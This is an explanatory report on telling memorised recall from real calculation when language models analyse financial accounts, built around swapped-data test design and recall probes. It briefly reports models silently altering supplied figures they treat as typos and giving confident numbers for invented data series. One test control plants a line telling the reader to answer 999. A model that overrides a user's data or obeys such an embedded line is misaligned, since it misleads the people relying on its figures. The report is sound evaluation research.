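# Whether language models repeat memorised financial summaries or calculate from new data

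## Where a model's figure can come from

A large language model is a program that writes text piece by piece, using patterns learned from a very large body of text. Analysts, accountants and investors give these models company accounts and ask for growth rates, ratios and summaries of results. The model sometimes calculates a figure from the accounts and sometimes repeats one that somebody else calculated, which may come from its training text or from another document the user supplied. Researchers in finance and machine learning try to tell these cases apart, mainly by changing the accounts and checking whether the answer changes to match.

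Suppose a company's revenue rose from $200m to $230m, and the company reported in its published summary that revenue was "up 15%". A user gives a model the accounts and asks how fast revenue grew. The model answers 15%, which is correct, since (230 − 200) / 200 = 0.15. But the model would give the same answer if it did not use the accounts and instead repeated the figure from the company's summary, which was in its training data.

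In *Measuring AI Reasoning*, Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) make the same point about tests of AI reasoning in general. A score that counts only final answers cannot distinguish a model that worked through a problem from one that reproduced a solution. Familiarity with the type of question can be enough to make the two hard to tell apart. They suggest that a model that has seen three school mathematics questions of a certain kind may have to reason through the fourth, while a model that has seen ten thousand may need little more than pattern completion for the next one. Questions about growth rates are among the most common in finance.

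### Parameters and prompt

A model's parameters are the numbers, often many billions of them, that training adjusts until the model predicts its training text well. Training can set them so that the model reproduces a passage or fact from that text in answer to a question, even though it has no stored copy to look up. Knowledge held this way is usually called parametric memory, the term used in *MemoReason* (Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues, 2026). *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) cites earlier findings that models retain only a small portion of what they are trained on, so a model may not be able to reproduce a figure that appeared in its training text.

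Financial figures get into training text through press releases, news stories and tables that people post online. *The Illusion of Generalization in Tabular Language Models* (2026) gives some clear examples from T4, a training corpus made of tables. One test question listed Netflix's opening, high, low and adjusted closing prices for 19 March 2020 and asked for the closing price. T4 contained the same row, including the closing price, 332.03. The adjusted close (the closing price corrected for dividends and share splits) was also 332.03, so a model could answer correctly either by recalling the row from training or by copying the adjusted close from the question.

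The training cutoff is the date after which nothing entered the training data, but companies do not always mean this date when they publish a "knowledge cutoff". For Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic lists a "reliable knowledge cutoff" of February 2025 and a training data cutoff of July 2025. The later date determines whether the model could have memorised a figure. Results published in May 2025 may be in its parameters, even though Anthropic does not vouch for its knowledge of that month. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), the documentation page for a newer model, gives June 2026 for both dates, so that model cannot have stored any company's results for the quarter that ended in September 2026.

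A model's stored information can also go out of date. *Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026) gives the example of a model whose training ended before the 2026 World Cup final. The model has Argentina stored as the reigning champions, so the user has to tell it that Spain won.

The user supplies the accounts in the prompt, which is everything the model receives: the instructions, the accounts, any attached documents and examples, and the conversation so far. Claude Fable 5.1 accepts prompts of about 555,000 words, enough for several annual reports and many old summaries. So the accounts the user wants analysed are often only part of the prompt.

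### Four routes to 15%

*Recall* is when a model produces a figure from what training stored in its parameters, without using the supplied data. In the example, the training data included "up 15%", either in the company's announcement or in a news story about it, and the model repeats the figure in response to the question.

*Look-up* means reading a figure that is already in the supplied data. Many sets of accounts have a column for the percentage change from the previous year. If the supplied accounts have one, the model only has to find the right row.

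*Copying* is repeating a figure from an earlier summary or example in the prompt, rather than from the data the user wants analysed. For example, an analyst might paste in an old write-up to show the model the house style, and the model might repeat the 15% from that write-up in the new summary.

*Calculation* means using the supplied data to work out a figure it does not contain. The model takes 200 and 230, finds the difference and divides.

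In recall, look-up and copying, the figure already exists and the model fetches it. This report calls all three "retrieval". Look-up and copying are mechanically similar, since the model reproduces a number from the prompt in both, but they differ in what the user asked for. If the user supplies the published summary as the material to work from, taking the figure 15% from it is look-up, which is proper. If the user supplies new accounts and includes the old summary only as a template, taking 15% from the template is copying. A "reference summary" is an earlier account of the original data, whether the model saw it in training or has it in the prompt.

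Telling a model to use only its memory, or only the text in the prompt, does not reliably work. In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) gave models general-knowledge questions together with a passage, and told them to ignore the passage and answer from what they already knew. GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model from December 2025, scored 89.2% when the passage agreed with its stored knowledge, 71.8% when the passage contradicted that knowledge implausibly, and 33.7% when it did so plausibly. When models were told to use only the passage, GPT-5.2 scored about 31 points lower with an implausible contradicting passage than with one that agreed with its stored knowledge. Each source therefore affected answers that were meant to come only from the other. The conflict made little difference only when the task was to copy a sentence from the passage. The tests did not involve company accounts, and OpenAI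 has since replaced GPT-5.2, but a company's own summary of last year's results would probably be a highly plausible passage.

A given model also has no fixed tendency to answer from memory or from the prompt. Fouilhé and colleagues gave 31 openly available models a false statement, such as a wrong capital city, and then asked about the same fact. In one of them, Qwen3-14B, changing only the form of the query, from a plain question to a sentence opening with "Of course", moved the rate of memorised answers by as much as 95 percentage points. They also found that a model may follow the prompt because it has nothing to recall, so following the prompt is not necessarily a sign of careful reading. Some small models almost never gave memorised answers when asked who wrote a book, because they had no book authors stored. Even without a false statement in the prompt, they got none right. Similarly,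 a model that sticks to the accounts of an obscure company may have nothing to recall about it, so its behaviour there is weak evidence about what it would do with Apple's accounts.

The routes can also reinforce one another. Xie and colleagues found in 2023 that models, including GPT-4, readily accepted a coherent passage that contradicted their memory when it was the only evidence in the prompt. When the prompt also contained text that agreed with their memory, they tended to stay with memory. If a company's original press release was in the model's training data, an analyst who supplies it alongside the restated accounts creates the same conditions.

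### Two things called retrieval

"Retrieval" also has a more common meaning in AI, which causes confusion here. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search system finds relevant documents and passes them to the model. *Total Recall?* (Crane, Karra and Soto, 2025), a Federal Reserve working paper on what a model knows about past economic statistics, distinguishes the terms in a footnote. It uses "recall" when a model estimates a historical quantity that was presumably in its training data, and "retrieval" when a model is backed by a search engine and reference documents. The paper tests the model without search.

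Their distinction is right, and it fits the four routes easily because the results of a document search always end up in the prompt. *Memory in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, explains that the system turns the documents it has found into text and adds them to the prompt before the model starts its answer. The model can then use them like anything else in the prompt. Taking a figure from new accounts that the search found is look-up, while repeating the growth rate from a two-year-old news story about the same company is copying, and neither is recall. A model with web search can also give a figure published yesterday, after its training cutoff, so giving a recent figure doesn't show that the figure was in the model's parameters.

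### One answer, several steps

Most financial figures involve several steps, and a model can recall the result of one step and calculate another. Say the same company has $46m of unpaid customer invoices at the end of the year, and the user asks for its days sales outstanding, a measure of how long customers take to pay.

| Step | What the model needs | Usual route |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Choose the formula | receivables ÷ revenue × 365 | recall |
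| Find the receivables | $46m | look-up |
| Find the revenue | $230m | look-up |
| Work it out | 46 ÷ 230 × 365 = 73 days | calculation |

The model did not memorise this answer, but it had to recall the formula, because the accounts do not contain it. Recall also introduces some of the ambiguity, since some analysts use the average of the opening and closing receivables. If the opening figure was $34m, the average is $40m and the answer is about 63 days. Both versions use the supplied data and differ only in the convention the model recalled.

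Designers of financial question sets have long separated look-up from calculation. For *FinQA* (2021), eleven finance professionals wrote questions about the earnings reports of large US companies. The accompanying system first picked the relevant facts out of the report, then wrote a short program of arithmetic operations, such as addition and division, to calculate the answer. *FinQA* also calls the first stage retrieval, but this report calls it look-up. Tighidet and colleagues similarly divide their questions into extractive ones, whose answers appear in the document, and others that need arithmetic or another kind of inference.

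A model can combine retrieval and calculation in one answer, so each step has to be considered separately. The most troublesome error is a remembered figure in the middle of a calculation. A model could recall the right formula, look up the right receivables and divide correctly, but use a revenue figure it remembered from an earlier version of the accounts. The working would look like a calculation, and most of it would be one. The arithmetic can also involve recall. Just as a person may remember that seven eights are fifty-six, a model that has met "from 200 to 230" often enough may have stored "15%" as a fact about those two numbers, whichever company they belong to. That sort of recall is harmless for a financial user because the answer still depends on the inputs. The user needs to know whether each company-specific figure in the answer came from the data supplied.

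### When the old answer is wrong

For a user who only wants to know how fast this company grew last year, the route does not matter. All four routes give 15%, and recall may well be the quickest. The route matters when the data have changed, because recall can still give the old figure.

The difference between a memorised figure and a calculated one is plainest when accounts are restated. Endava, a technology services company, reported revenue of £178.5m for the quarter to March 2026, down 8.4% on the year (Endava, 2026). In November, the company told investors not to rely on its figures for that quarter or the two before it, according to EconoTimes' *Endava Expects Fiscal 2026 Restatement After Missing Annual Report Deadline* (2026). It does not expect to restate the previous fiscal year, so the year-earlier revenue, which the reported decline implies was about £194.9m, should stand. If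 the corrected revenue for the quarter were £174m (an invented figure), the decline would be 10.7%. A model with a training cutoff of June 2026 may have memorised the 8.4% figure, but it cannot have memorised a correction made after that date.

Figures also change without anyone having made an error. EconoTimes' *Payward Recasts Q2 Adjusted Revenue to $498 Million* (2026) reports that Payward, the company behind the crypto exchange Kraken, revised its second-quarter adjusted revenue from $508m to $498m after reclassifying some minor deductions. Any growth rate measured from that quarter now has a different base. When statistics are revised, the number a model has memorised may not match any published figure. Crane and colleagues found that the GDP growth figures recalled by Claude Sonnet 3.5, a 2024 model, looked like a mixture of first estimates and later revisions.

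Serious restatements are fairly rare. *Financial Restatements and Auditor Turnover* (2025), by the PCAOB, the US body that oversees company auditors, reports a rate of around 3% a year from 2005 to 2024. It counts only cases in which a company formally disclosed that investors should no longer rely on earlier statements. Restatements of every kind fell from 477 to 391 in 2025, according to Ideagen's *Financial restatements report*.

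New quarterly results create far more opportunities for error, since every listed company in the United States reports them every three months. A model cannot recall results published after its training cutoff, but it may have memorised the previous quarter's, and the previous quarter's write-up is the sort of document people paste into a prompt as a template. The old and new figures are often close, so an outdated one is easy to miss.

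An analyst may also ask about a hypothetical scenario, such as what the operating margin would have been if wages had risen by another 5%, or whether a borrower would still meet the terms of its loan after losing its largest customer. The published figures don't reflect these changes, and nobody has published figures that do, so the model has to calculate them.

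## How a swapped-data test works and what each answer means

In a swapped-data test, the tester asks a model the same question about two versions of a company's accounts, one original and one altered, and compares the answers. If the alteration changes the correct answer, a model that calculates should give the new figure, while one that repeats a stored figure will give the old one.

### The procedure

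1. Choose a question whose answer follows from the supplied figures by a fixed formula. Revenue growth qualifies. "Was it a good year?" does not, because nobody can compute the right answer for the altered accounts.
2. Ask the question about the original accounts and record the answer.
3. Alter the inputs, along with every other figure in the accounts that depends on them.
4. Compute the new correct answer, and also the wrong answers that likely mistakes would produce.
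5. Ask the question about the altered accounts in a new conversation, and repeat it enough times to see how much the replies vary.
6. Classify each reply as the new correct answer, the original answer, a mixed answer (one altered input combined with one original input), some other figure, or a refusal.

Step 2 can also serve as a filter. *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering* (2021), an early test of this kind, replaced the answer in a passage with a substitute and counted only the questions a model had answered correctly before the swap. Without that filter, a wrong answer on altered data may only mean that the model can't answer that kind of question.

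But the filter doesn't show that the model had anything to recall. If it had nothing, counting repeated answers reveals little, as *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models* (2024) notes. So a careful tester also asks for the growth rate without supplying any accounts, to see whether the model can still produce 15%.

Step 5 uses a new conversation because the old accounts would otherwise still be in the prompt, and the model could copy the 15% from them. Seeing both versions also makes an alteration easier to spot. In *All That Glisters Is Not Gold* (2026), a benchmark of altered financial text, models did substantially better at detecting misinformation when they could compare the text with the original.

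Repeating the test matters because models normally pick their words partly at random. Testers often turn this randomness off by setting the "temperature", which controls it, to zero. That makes the result easier to reproduce, but most people use models with the randomness on, and an old figure that then appears once in thirty replies may never appear at temperature zero.

### Counting the answers

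Two rates summarise the replies on altered data:

follow rate = replies that match the new correct answer ÷ all replies

repeat rate = replies that match the original answer ÷ all replies

The follow rate and the repeat rate need not add up to 100%, since some replies will be mixed answers, slips or refusals. For example, if 90 of 100 replies give the new answer, 4 give the original and 6 give something else, the follow rate is 90% and the repeat rate is 4%.

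Published studies often divide by something other than all replies, which can make the same behaviour look very different. *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering* uses a "memorization ratio", p_o / (p_o + p_s), where p_o is the share of original answers and p_s the share of substitute answers. This ratio leaves out every other reply, and here it comes to 4 / 94, or 4.3%. Tighidet and colleagues divide by wrong answers only, which would give 4 / 10, or 40%. If a much weaker model gave 4 new answers, 4 original ones and 92 others, its repeat rate would still be 4%, but its memorization ratio would be 50%. None of these measures is a mistake, but readers need to check the denominators before comparing studies.

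### Working through the example

In the running example, revenue rises from $200m to $230m, so growth is 15%. Suppose the tester multiplies every amount in the accounts by 0.8, so that revenue rises from $160m to $184m. Growth is now 24 / 160, which is still 15%. Any common factor k cancels out, because (230k − 200k) / 200k is always 0.15. Profit margins, days sales outstanding and every other ratio of two amounts of money also stay the same. A model that recalls the original answer and a model that calculates from the new data will both output 15%, so this swap cannot distinguish between them.

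Now suppose the tester changes the two figures to $160m and $200m. The possible answers separate:

| Reply | Calculation behind it | Likely explanation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 25% | (200 − 160) / 160 | calculated from the altered accounts |
| 15% | (230 − 200) / 200 | repeated the original answer |
| 0% | (200 − 200) / 200 | altered current year, original previous year |
| 43.75% | (230 − 160) / 160 | original current year, altered previous year |
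| 20% | (200 − 160) / 200 | right figures, divided by the wrong year |

Computing the mixed answers in advance lets a tester recognise a reply of 43.75% as correct arithmetic on an old revenue figure. Otherwise it would look like a calculation error. In the last row, by contrast, the model used the new data but made an ordinary mistake unrelated to memory.

The example has a flaw because the altered revenue for the current year, $200m, equals the original revenue for the previous year. A reply of 0% could come from a model that remembered the old $200m or from one that read the new $200m twice. Changing the altered pair to $160m and $204m fixes this. The correct answer becomes 27.5%, the mixed answers become 2% and 43.75%, and no altered figure matches an original one.

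Questions with more inputs need more of this checking. If a formula uses four figures, each of which could be old or new, there are sixteen combinations, and fourteen of them mix old and new figures. A short program can compute the answer for all sixteen and reject any swap in which two answers match after rounding.

### Real and invented companies

A low follow rate has at least two possible causes. The model may be drawing on what it has stored about the company, or the altered figures may simply make harder sums. To separate these, the tester varies the company's name as well as its figures:

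| | Original figures | Altered figures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Real name** | Recall and calculation both give 15%. This cell gives the ordinary score. | Recall gives 15% and calculation gives 25%. This is the main test. |
| **Invented name** | The name offers nothing to recall, but distinctive figures might still identify the company. | Neither name nor figures match anything stored. This cell measures plain ability to do the sum. |

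Most of the evidence comes from comparing accuracy between cells. If accuracy falls when only the name changes, the familiar name was helping. If changing the figures lowers accuracy by the same amount for real and invented companies, the new sums are probably harder. If it lowers accuracy mainly under the real name, that suggests the model is relying on stored figures for the company.

In a hypothetical test, accuracy with the real name drops from 96% on the original figures to 84% on altered ones, a fall of 12 points. With an invented name, it drops from 94% to 91%, a fall of 3 points. The harder sums therefore account for about 3 of the 12 points, and the other 9 come from putting a familiar name next to unfamiliar figures. This doesn't prove that the model repeated old answers, so the tester also has to check whether the replies contain 15%.

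The bottom right cell also shows how often matches happen by coincidence. If a model sometimes replies 15% about an invented company with altered figures, it can't be recalling that company's results, so the tester should expect about as many accidental matches under the real name. Tighidet and colleagues published a test of this type, with versions that change only the names, only the values, both or neither.

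The invented-name cells are useful only to the extent that the model can't tell which real company the data came from. It may recognise a company from a share price given to the penny, like Netflix's 332.03 in the training table described earlier. It can also recognise one from the surrounding text. *The Memorization Problem* (Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu, 2025) reports that a 2024 model could often name the company behind an earnings call after the names, dates and numbers had been masked.

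### Changes that should and should not matter

A model might also pass by accident, because it changes its answer whenever anything in the prompt changes. Controls catch this. Take a young company that has $120m in cash at the end of the year and spends $10m a month more than it brings in. Its cash runway, the time until the money runs out, is 120 / 10 = 12 months. The tester can alter the material in several ways:

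| Version | Correct reply | A telling wrong reply |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original accounts | 12 months | |
| Monthly spending rises to $15m | 8 months | 12, the original answer |
| The number of research projects changes | 12 months | anything else |
| The prompt also has another company's accounts, with $210m in cash and $14m a month going out | 12 months | 15, the other company's runway |
| The prompt also has the company's cash from two years earlier, $108m | 12 months | 10.8, from the outdated balance |
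| The document contains a line telling the reader to answer 999 | 12 months | 999 |
| Monthly spending is missing | a refusal | 12, or any other figure |

A model that always replied "12 months" would be right in five of these seven versions and would score 71% without using the data. An average over all the versions hides the behaviour the test is meant to detect, so the versions where the correct answer changes need a separate score.

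The missing-data version is underused. With spending removed, no calculation can produce an answer, so the tester doesn't have to work out whether the model calculated or recalled. For a real company, the tester can delete the previous year's revenue and ask for the growth rate. If the deletion was thorough, a reply of exactly 15% almost has to come from memory. But if the notes still show the increase in dollars, the model can subtract it from this year's revenue to get the previous year's, then calculate the growth rate from the data supplied.

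Some models readily guess or fill gaps even when they have nothing to recall, which is another reason to run the same deletion on an invented company. Tighidet and colleagues include questions whose answers should stay the same after the swap and questions the model should refuse to answer.

### Swaps that break the accounts

The figures in a set of accounts depend on one another. Assets equal liabilities plus equity, profit appears in both the income statement and the cash flow statement, and the closing cash balance appears in both the cash flow statement and the balance sheet. A tester who changes only one number produces accounts that could not be true.

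Suppose the original accounts show revenue of $230m, costs of $180m and operating profit of $50m. The tester changes revenue to $200m and leaves the other figures unchanged, so the accounts now contradict each other. A model can use the stated revenue of $200m, or add costs and profit to get $230m. If it reports growth of 15%, the figure based on $230m, it may have calculated revenue from costs and profit rather than recalled the original summary.

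*FINVERBENCH* (Panda, 2026) tested whether models can detect financial statements that don't add up. Panda took filings from 43 large US companies, changed one figure at a time, mostly by between 0.5% and 20%, and asked models whether the statements were consistent. Fourteen models completed a sample of 62 altered sets of statements and 43 untouched ones. Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model from Anthropic, flagged every altered set and none of the untouched ones. Seven other models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, flagged every set, altered or not, so their 100% detection rate doesn't show that they can tell the two apart.

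The prompt contributed to the false alarms. It listed sums for the models to check, and some of those sums work only if the statement shows every line. GPT-4.1 added up Cisco's cash, receivables and inventory, got $18.2bn, and reported a conflict with total current assets of $35.0bn. The addition was right, but the simplified statement left out Cisco's other current assets. Panda therefore presents the results as a diagnosis of behaviour under one prompt, not as a ranking of models.

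Claude Sonnet 4's perfect score also overstates how well it detects altered figures. Raising $532m by 0.5% gives $534.66m, which stands out in a statement that otherwise uses whole millions, and the model sometimes cited such decimals as its reason. After Panda rounded the altered figures, the model's detection rate fell from 100% to 79%, still with no false alarms. Anyone building a swapped-data test should round altered figures to match the rest of the statement, or the model can identify them by their decimals.

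These models had instructions to look for errors. A model asked to calculate a growth rate may not check the balance sheet, and *FINVERBENCH* doesn't measure whether it would. But at least one model found most of the inconsistencies even after rounding, so a tester can't assume that a model will miss inconsistencies in the accounts.

Checking for breaks afterwards is difficult. Panda's checking program, which applied 15 accounting rules, caught only 53% of the altered sets. With 30 rules it caught them all, but it also rejected all the clean statements, because the extra rules needed lines that were missing. It is safer to choose a few basic inputs and calculate everything else from them with formulas. Tighidet and colleagues do something similar with written rules that preserve totals and keep values within plausible ranges. The tester should also confirm that the altered figure is in the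 prompt, because 119 of the 1,942 changes in *FINVERBENCH* affected a line that the statements did not display.

### Leftovers, odd values and suspected typing errors

Annual reports often repeat important figures. Revenue may appear in the income statement, the chief executive's letter, a chart and a note on regional sales. If the tester misses one of these, the old figure stays in the prompt and the model can repeat it from there. The reply will look like recall, even though the model correctly read a document that now contains two conflicting figures.

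Older experiments suggest that original data left in the text pulls models towards the original answer. *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (2022) gave models several passages at once and found a bias towards the original answer when the swap covered only some of them. When the swap covered all of them, between 2% and 15% of memorisation remained.

The evidence is mixed on whether models accept a sensible altered figure more readily than an absurd one, such as revenue of $230m changed to $23bn. GPT-5.2's low score with implausible passages, in the experiment by Sun and colleagues described earlier, is consistent with this, but *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* found the reverse in its models. Earlier work had used some very poor substitutes, such as the song title "Heartbreak Hotel" as the answer to a question about which team the Lions played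 on Thanksgiving. When the substitutes made more sense, the models gave the original answers more often. It therefore makes sense to use several sizes of change, from a small restatement to a large hypothetical one, and to report the rates for each.

The new answer must differ from the original by more than the rounding that the scorer allows. For example, if the tester cuts revenue from $230m to $229.6m, growth falls from 15% to 14.8%, and a model that rounds to the nearest whole number will still output 15%.

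A model that guesses is more likely to be right by chance when the answer is a round number, because companies often grow by figures such as 10% or 15%. The altered answer can also match a real figure by accident. If the company grew by 25% in some earlier year, a model might recall that 25% and appear to have calculated it. An answer such as 27.5% is better, but testers should first check that the company never reported it.

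A model that recognises the company may also treat the altered figure as a mistake. It might correct $200m to $230m, with or without mentioning the change. Tighidet and colleagues reproduce written working in which a small model considers whether a year in an invented document is a typo before using it correctly. Correcting the figure is a bad response if the accounts are a genuine restatement, but it may be reasonable if they are full of contradictions.

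The tester can reduce the ambiguity by saying in the prompt that the figures are restated or hypothetical. This makes the test easier by warning the model that its stored figures are out of date, so it makes sense to run the question both with and without the warning. If the old answer disappears with the warning, the model could use the new figures but didn't do so without it. Scorers also need a rule for replies such as "25%, although the company originally reported 15%". That reply follows the new data, but a program that only searches for "15%" would count it as a repeat.

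### How many trials it takes

A model that answers 100 altered questions without repeating the original answer could still have a true repeat rate of about 3%. If each reply independently has a probability r of being a repeat, the chance of seeing none in n replies is (1 − r)ⁿ. With r at 3% and n at 100, that is 0.97¹⁰⁰, or a little under 5%. At the usual 95% confidence level, 3% is therefore roughly the highest rate consistent with seeing no repeats.

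A convenient approximation is that zero events in n trials leave room for a true rate of up to 3/n. Getting the limit down to 0.1% takes about 3,000 trials. The same arithmetic applies to controls. Claude Sonnet 4's record of no false alarms in 43 untouched statements sounds impressive, but Panda calculates that it allows a true rate of up to 8.2%. (The rule of thumb gives 7%; the difference comes from a slightly more cautious formula.)

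A 3% rate can matter a lot in practice. If a model writes a report with 50 figures, and each has an independent 3% chance of being out of date, the chance that at least one is out of date is 1 − 0.97⁵⁰, or about 78%.

Independence is also a strong assumption. A tester who asks one question 100 times learns a lot about that question but little about others. Asking ten questions about each of ten companies provides more information than that, but less than 100 independent questions would, because a model that has memorised one company's results will tend to fail on several questions about it. Tighidet and colleagues allow for this by resampling whole documents when they calculate their margins of error.

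### The argument that skill cannot be identified

Lopez-Lira and colleagues argue that some tests of this kind can never work, however many trials they include. They mean tests that ask a model to "forecast" events from before its training cutoff. For example, a tester might give a model trained in 2023 the economic data for 2015, tell it to ignore everything later, and ask whether growth in the next quarter will exceed 2.5%. If the model answers correctly, the tester can't tell whether it forecast the result or remembered it.

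Their formal argument compares two models. The actual model has parameters θ, which come from training on text from before and after the date in question. The hypothetical model has parameters θ_t, which the same training would have produced from text up to that date only. The researcher wants the hypothetical model's answer because that model has no hindsight, but can observe only the actual model's answers.

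Suppose the model replies "above 2.5%". Without hindsight, it might have said the same, or it might have said "below". The actual model, the prompt and the reply would be identical in either case, so the researcher cannot tell from the reply which is true. The proof assumes only that, for each possible answer, some setting of the parameters would produce it. It holds for any number of prompts, including instructions to disregard later events. It also holds after extra training intended to make the model forget, unless someone can look inside the model and verify that the information has gone.

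On this view, wrong forecasts are no more informative than right ones. A model that wrongly predicts strong growth may have attempted an accurate forecast and failed, or it may have imitated an economist of 2015 using what it learned about the forecasts of the time.

The proof is correct but establishes less than it seems to, because it does not depend on the model having memorised anything. The same construction would show that we cannot tell from a model's replies what it would have said if its training text had contained no cookery books. The argument has force in forecasting because of separate evidence that models have memorised economic outcomes and that those outcomes affect their answers. Lopez-Lira and colleagues say the two explanations are inseparable "without additional assumptions", so a researcher who can defend such an assumption may still be able to separate them.

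They also say the problem does not arise for "future-invariant" tasks, where the model with hindsight and the model without it would give the same answer. They list extracting names, dates and reported numbers as probably safe, and forecasting, judging tone and identifying risks as unsafe. They warn that even extraction can go wrong if the model has memorised the particular fact. Calculating a growth rate from two supplied figures belongs with extraction, because nothing that happened after the accounts came out can change the result of (200 − 160) / 160.

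A swapped-data test checks whether a model's answer depends on the figures in the prompt by changing those figures. Suppose a program draws a company's revenue for each of two years at random from the whole numbers between 150 and 250, which gives 10,201 possible pairs. If the model gives the right growth rate for nearly every pair in a large sample, it can't be retrieving a stored growth rate for the company, because at most a few of those answers ever appeared in print. The model may still have memorised some of the sums, as people memorise seven times eight, but its answers would still depend on the figures in the prompt.

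So the argument doesn't prevent us from concluding that a model used the altered data, but it still applies to the original data, where recall and calculation both give 15%. A model could recall the stored figure whenever it matches the accounts and calculate only when the two conflict. Such a model could get a perfect score on the altered accounts, so a perfect score there doesn't prove that the model reasoned on the original questions.

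A swapped-data test is less reliable for forecasts than for calculations, because nobody knows what would have happened to the company if its revenue had really been $200m. If a trading prediction stays the same after the swap, the model may have ignored the new figures, or the new figures may not justify a different prediction.

### What a pass and a failure leave open

A reply of 25% shows that the model used the altered revenue figures on that occasion, but the 15% may still be stored in its parameters. Lopez-Lira and colleagues point out that any test for memorised information gives only a lower bound on what the model has memorised, because a different prompt may bring out more, as rewording the query did in the study by Fouilhé and colleagues. Passing the test with two clean lines of revenue is also weak evidence that the model would do the same with a 200-page filing that has last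 year's summary attached, where it has to find the right figures and could repeat an old answer instead.

A reply of 15% is harder to interpret because it could come from several sources: recall, a leftover figure in the document, a calculation from lines the tester forgot to change, a silent correction of a supposed misprint, or luck. The tester can distinguish most of these by running the question again with one thing changed. If the model still answers 15% when the company has an invented name, the likely source is a leftover figure or an unaltered line. If the 15% disappears under the invented name but remains when the real name is kept and the prompt says the figures are restated, recall becomes much more likely. If the model answers 15% without any accounts, it has the figure stored, though it could still have reached 15% another way when it had the accounts.

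Wrong answers that match neither figure need the same care. A model may score worse on altered accounts without ever answering 15%. A low repeat rate then rules out only the simplest explanation, that the model is repeating a memorised answer. The model might have put one remembered input into the formula, which the mixed answers would reveal. It might also be generally less accurate with unfamiliar companies. Comparing accuracy across the four cells would test for this familiarity effect.

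## What financial figures models recall without being given data

A model's recall should be tested before it is given altered accounts, because it can't repeat a growth rate it never memorised. If the model gives a company's original growth rate, say 15%, without seeing any accounts, that company is worth using in the test with altered accounts. If it gives no answer or a different rate, such as 8%, a later answer of 15% on the altered accounts more likely came from an old figure left in the document.

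The basic probe names a data series and a date, and the tester switches off web search and other tools. Kotawala (2026), in *NumLeak*, asked models for the stock market's return in a named month and told them to reply with only a signed percentage. *MemGuard-Alpha* (2026) instead gives the model an unfinished sentence to complete, such as "On January 15, 2021, AAPL stock closed at".

Models often answer questions about financial figures correctly without being given the data. In *Profit Mirage* (2025), average accuracy on questions about past prices was 85%. But a model can also produce a plausible number without remembering anything, and Kotawala designed *NumLeak* to distinguish such guesses from recall.

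### Market returns from memory

Kotawala's main series was the monthly return of the US stock market minus the return on Treasury bills. It comes from the Fama–French data library, a free collection that finance researchers use as a standard reference. Kotawala compared the models' answers with the published values on four measures:

- Correlation: whether the answers rise and fall with the true returns. It can be high even if every answer is too large or too small.
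- Mean absolute error: the average miss, in percentage points.
- Close hits: the share of answers within 0.25 percentage points of the truth.
- Sign accuracy: the share of answers with the right direction. A model that always guessed "up" would do fairly well, because the market rises in most months.

A model that makes plausible guesses can get many of the signs right and even achieve a modest correlation, but its guesses will rarely be within 0.25 points of the actual figure. Kotawala therefore treats good scores as a sign of memory only when a model achieves them on all four measures.

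| Model | Close hits | Right sign | Correlation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 60% | 97% | 0.99 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 35% | 94% | 0.97 |
| GPT-5.4 | 48% | 89% | 0.94 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12% | 73% | 0.57 |

Each row combines three random samples of 40 months between 1963 and 2022. In a separate sample of 40 months, Opus's average error was 0.29 points. A single sample can be misleading. Haiku's correlation ranged from 0.24 to 0.74 across its three samples, and GPT-5.4's was only 0.70 in Kotawala's first run.

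The answers in Sonnet's row follow the true returns closely, but about two-thirds of them are off by more than 0.25 points. If a model recalls a company's original growth of 15% with similar error in a swapped-data test, it may answer 14.6% or 15.4% on the altered accounts, and a scorer who counts only exact matches with 15% will miss the recalled figure.

Recall was even better for the S&P 500, the best-known index of large US companies. Opus came within 0.25 points for all 40 months tested, and GPT-5.4 did so for 63% of them. Opus and Sonnet were also nearly perfect on US unemployment and inflation, although unemployment usually changes so little from month to month that coming within 0.25 points is easy to achieve.

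The same library has related series, such as the return on small companies minus the return on large ones. On five of these, none of the four models scored more than 15% close hits. This is good evidence that the models weren't just generating plausible returns, because a model doing that should do about equally well on all six series. The models may still have stored some information about the five series, since Opus's correlation was 0.75 for the company-size series and 0.45 for momentum, which compares stocks that recently did well with stocks that recently did poorly.

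The market series had a correlation of 0.99 with the S&P 500 in the months tested, and the press reports that index every day. Opus may therefore have learned its figures from news stories rather than from the library's own file. The source hardly matters for a swapped-data test, because either way the model has a figure it could repeat.

Kotawala also asked models about five invented series, including a "Gleason-Zeta volatility-conditioned residual factor". Three Anthropic models refused all 180 questions. Five models from OpenAI, DeepSeek and Meta gave a number for 295 out of 300, including GPT-5.4-nano, a small model whose answers about the real market return had a correlation of −0.32 with the true values. A confident number is therefore no evidence that a model remembers the figure. Refusing isn't good evidence that it doesn't know the figure either, because Llama-3.1-8B refused every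 question about the Fama–French series but answered every one about the S&P 500, mostly badly.

Opus answered 57% of the questions about the 14 months from January 2025 to February 2026, which are near or beyond the end of the models' training data, and Sonnet answered 21%. Both had answered nearly all the questions about earlier months. Their correlations on the months they did answer stayed at 0.98 or above. Kotawala interprets this pattern as the models recalling figures up to a boundary and refusing to answer after it. The drop in answers supports that interpretation, but the correlations add little, because Sonnet answered for only three of the 14 months.

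A model that could state two figures could not always compare them. When Kotawala asked Sonnet which of two months had the higher market return, it was right 52.5% of the time, about the same as chance. Asking it to think step by step also made its recall worse. Close hits fell from 34% to 15%, and the correlation fell from 0.98 to 0.78. To find out what a model has stored, a tester should therefore ask for only the number, even if the model is asked to show its working in the swapped-data test that follows.

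### How many exposures it takes

Nobody outside the companies that trained Opus and GPT-5.4 knows how often a given figure appeared in the models' training text. To control the number of appearances, Kotawala invented a monthly series of 480 random values and trained a small open model, Qwen-2.5-1.5B, on text that stated each value 0, 1, 5 or 20 times. Training made eight passes over the text, so a value stated once appeared eight times during training.

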